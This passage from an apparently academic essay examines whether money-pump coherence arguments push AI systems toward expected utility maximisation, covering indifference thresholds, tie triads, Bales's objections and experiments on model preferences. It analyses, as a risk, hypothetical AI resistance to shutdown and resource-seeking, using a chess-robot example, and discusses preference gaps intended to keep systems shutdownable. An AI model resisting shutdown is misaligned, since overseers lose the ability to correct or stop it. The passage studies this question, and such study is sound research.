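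The next premise is that someone will exploit the weakness or foresee the danger. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) doubts that this risk is large and argues that a system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and own the right goods. An adversary with those advantages could often use fraud, better information or force instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against these.

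The danger to an agent with a threshold also depends on the threshold's size, δ. The agent loses less than δ on each pass through a three-item loop with one strictly preferred trade. A small threshold may therefore cause too little loss for anyone to exploit or fix it, unless the trader can repeat the loop many times. A large threshold can cause larger losses, so people are more likely to notice it. If thresholds are corrected at all, those that remain should mostly be small.

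The premise that training or self-correction will remove the violation is the hardest to defend. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique of Omohundro's argument, objected that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. An agent that loses money on ties can keep what it holds unless an offer is strictly better, remember what it has turned down, or, if the cause is position bias, consider each offer in both orders. Each remedy reduces or stops the losses without making indifference transitive. Pressure from traders could therefore change how an agent settles its ties but leave the ties in place.

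Bales points out that instead of making a system fully consistent, a developer could put the same effort into other abilities, such as financial reasoning, that might protect the system better. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when a system describes the world in fine detail.

Another of his objections is weaker for ties than for cycles. Suppose an AI with a strict cycle designs a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of the original's strict preferences, so it may pay for a swap that is worse by the original's preferences. With a tie triad, the designer can keep A ≻ C and add A ≻ B and B ≻ C. The successor might then pay $5 to swap print B for print A, but even on the original's utility scale, this leaves it $2.50 better off. An agent can therefore give up ties more easily than cycles, although ties are also less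 dangerous to keep.

The evidence on how training affects ties is indirect. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles. A shrinking indifference threshold would explain this, but so would weaker position bias or less random answers. A direct test would train a model on trades in which accepting ties loses money, then check whether the model lost its tie triads or only learned to refuse tied offers.

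Bales suggests a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious danger. This seems right for ties too. His conclusion is compatible with a system that ranks options carefully when it negotiates with strangers and ignores small differences elsewhere.

### Why irrational preferences might not disappear

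Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. In the coherence argument, they are grounds for predicting that advanced AI systems will not have those preferences. Thornley separates the two claims, and the distinction is especially important for ties.

Under Gustafsson's premises, the collector that notices every dollar is irrational because of one specially designed series of four offers, however unlikely it is to face them. A prediction about real systems also requires that the agent receive such offers often enough for the losses to affect its training or design. An agent that never receives such offers could have irrational preferences for its whole existence without losing any money.

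Bales gives the example of company boards, which often decide by majority vote and so can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Boards continue to vote this way despite strong competition between companies, presumably because the cycles rarely cause serious harm or because voting has other benefits. If institutions can survive with strict cycles, a milder fault like a tie triad may also persist.

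Ties could also disappear even if they were not irrational. Developers who use a language model to grade essays want it to detect small differences in quality, and training it to do so would shrink its threshold even if no one ever offered it a trade. Fewer tie triads would then show that the model had become a better judge, not that money pumps had shaped its preferences.

### What a threshold leaves of goal-directed behaviour

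The coherence argument matters mainly because people infer that if advanced AI maximises expected utility, it may resist shutdown and seek resources, as in Omohundro's chess example. Intransitive ties probably wouldn't make an agent much safer, because a semiorder already has a utility function and the threshold changes the agent's behaviour only when the options are close.

Suppose an agent always picks an option to which it strictly prefers no other. Its choice is then within δ of the best available, and if one option beats all the others by more than δ, the agent must choose it. The same holds for gambles if the threshold applies to expected utility. The agent is therefore an approximate maximiser, and the approximation is good when δ is small compared with what is at stake.

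If a chess robot values each win equally, has a threshold of ten wins, and expects to win 1,000 more games by staying on, it strictly prefers staying on to being switched off. But reducing the chance of shutdown by one percentage point is worth only ten wins, which is not enough to create a strict preference. The robot might ignore 20 separate precautions of that size, yet adopt all 20 if they came as a single plan worth 200 wins. A threshold can thus make an agent ignore small steps without changing what it does about large ones.

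Experiments also provide more direct evidence about goal-directed behaviour than the coherence argument does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, and the models valued intermediate states more consistently as means to an end. None of these results depends on whether anyone could exploit the models. A score of 60% doesn't rule out an indifference threshold, because an agent indifferent between the two best paintings would often save the second-best.

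Knowing that a system maximises expected utility is not enough to predict what it will do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent is maximising utility if it wants a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, even though it makes the same trades as an agent caught in a money pump. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so predicting whether a system will resist shutdown or seek resources requires evidence about what it wants.

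Preferential gaps could make a larger difference, because they can be wide. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. In Koida's model, where a gap is an infinite threshold, no improvement to the egg would create a preference. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that allow people to shut them down. For example, the chess robot could have a gap between any outcome with an early shutdown and any outcome with a late one, but still prefer more wins when the shutdown time is the same.

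| Choice | Exact maximiser | Threshold of ten wins | Gap between early and late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on and win 1,000 more games, or be switched off | Stays on | Stays on | No preference |
| Take a free precaution worth five wins, or not | Takes it | Indifferent | No preference |
| Use a strategy worth 20 more wins, with no effect on shutdown | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |

Wentworth and Lorell think their argument counts against this kind of proposal, because an agent with gaps might have an incentive to close them. If they are wrong, a gap could leave the robot neutral about shutdown and still able to play well. A threshold can't do both, because it would have to be at least 1,000 to make the robot indifferent to losing 1,000 wins, and the robot would then have no reason to prefer a strategy that won 20 or even 900 more games.
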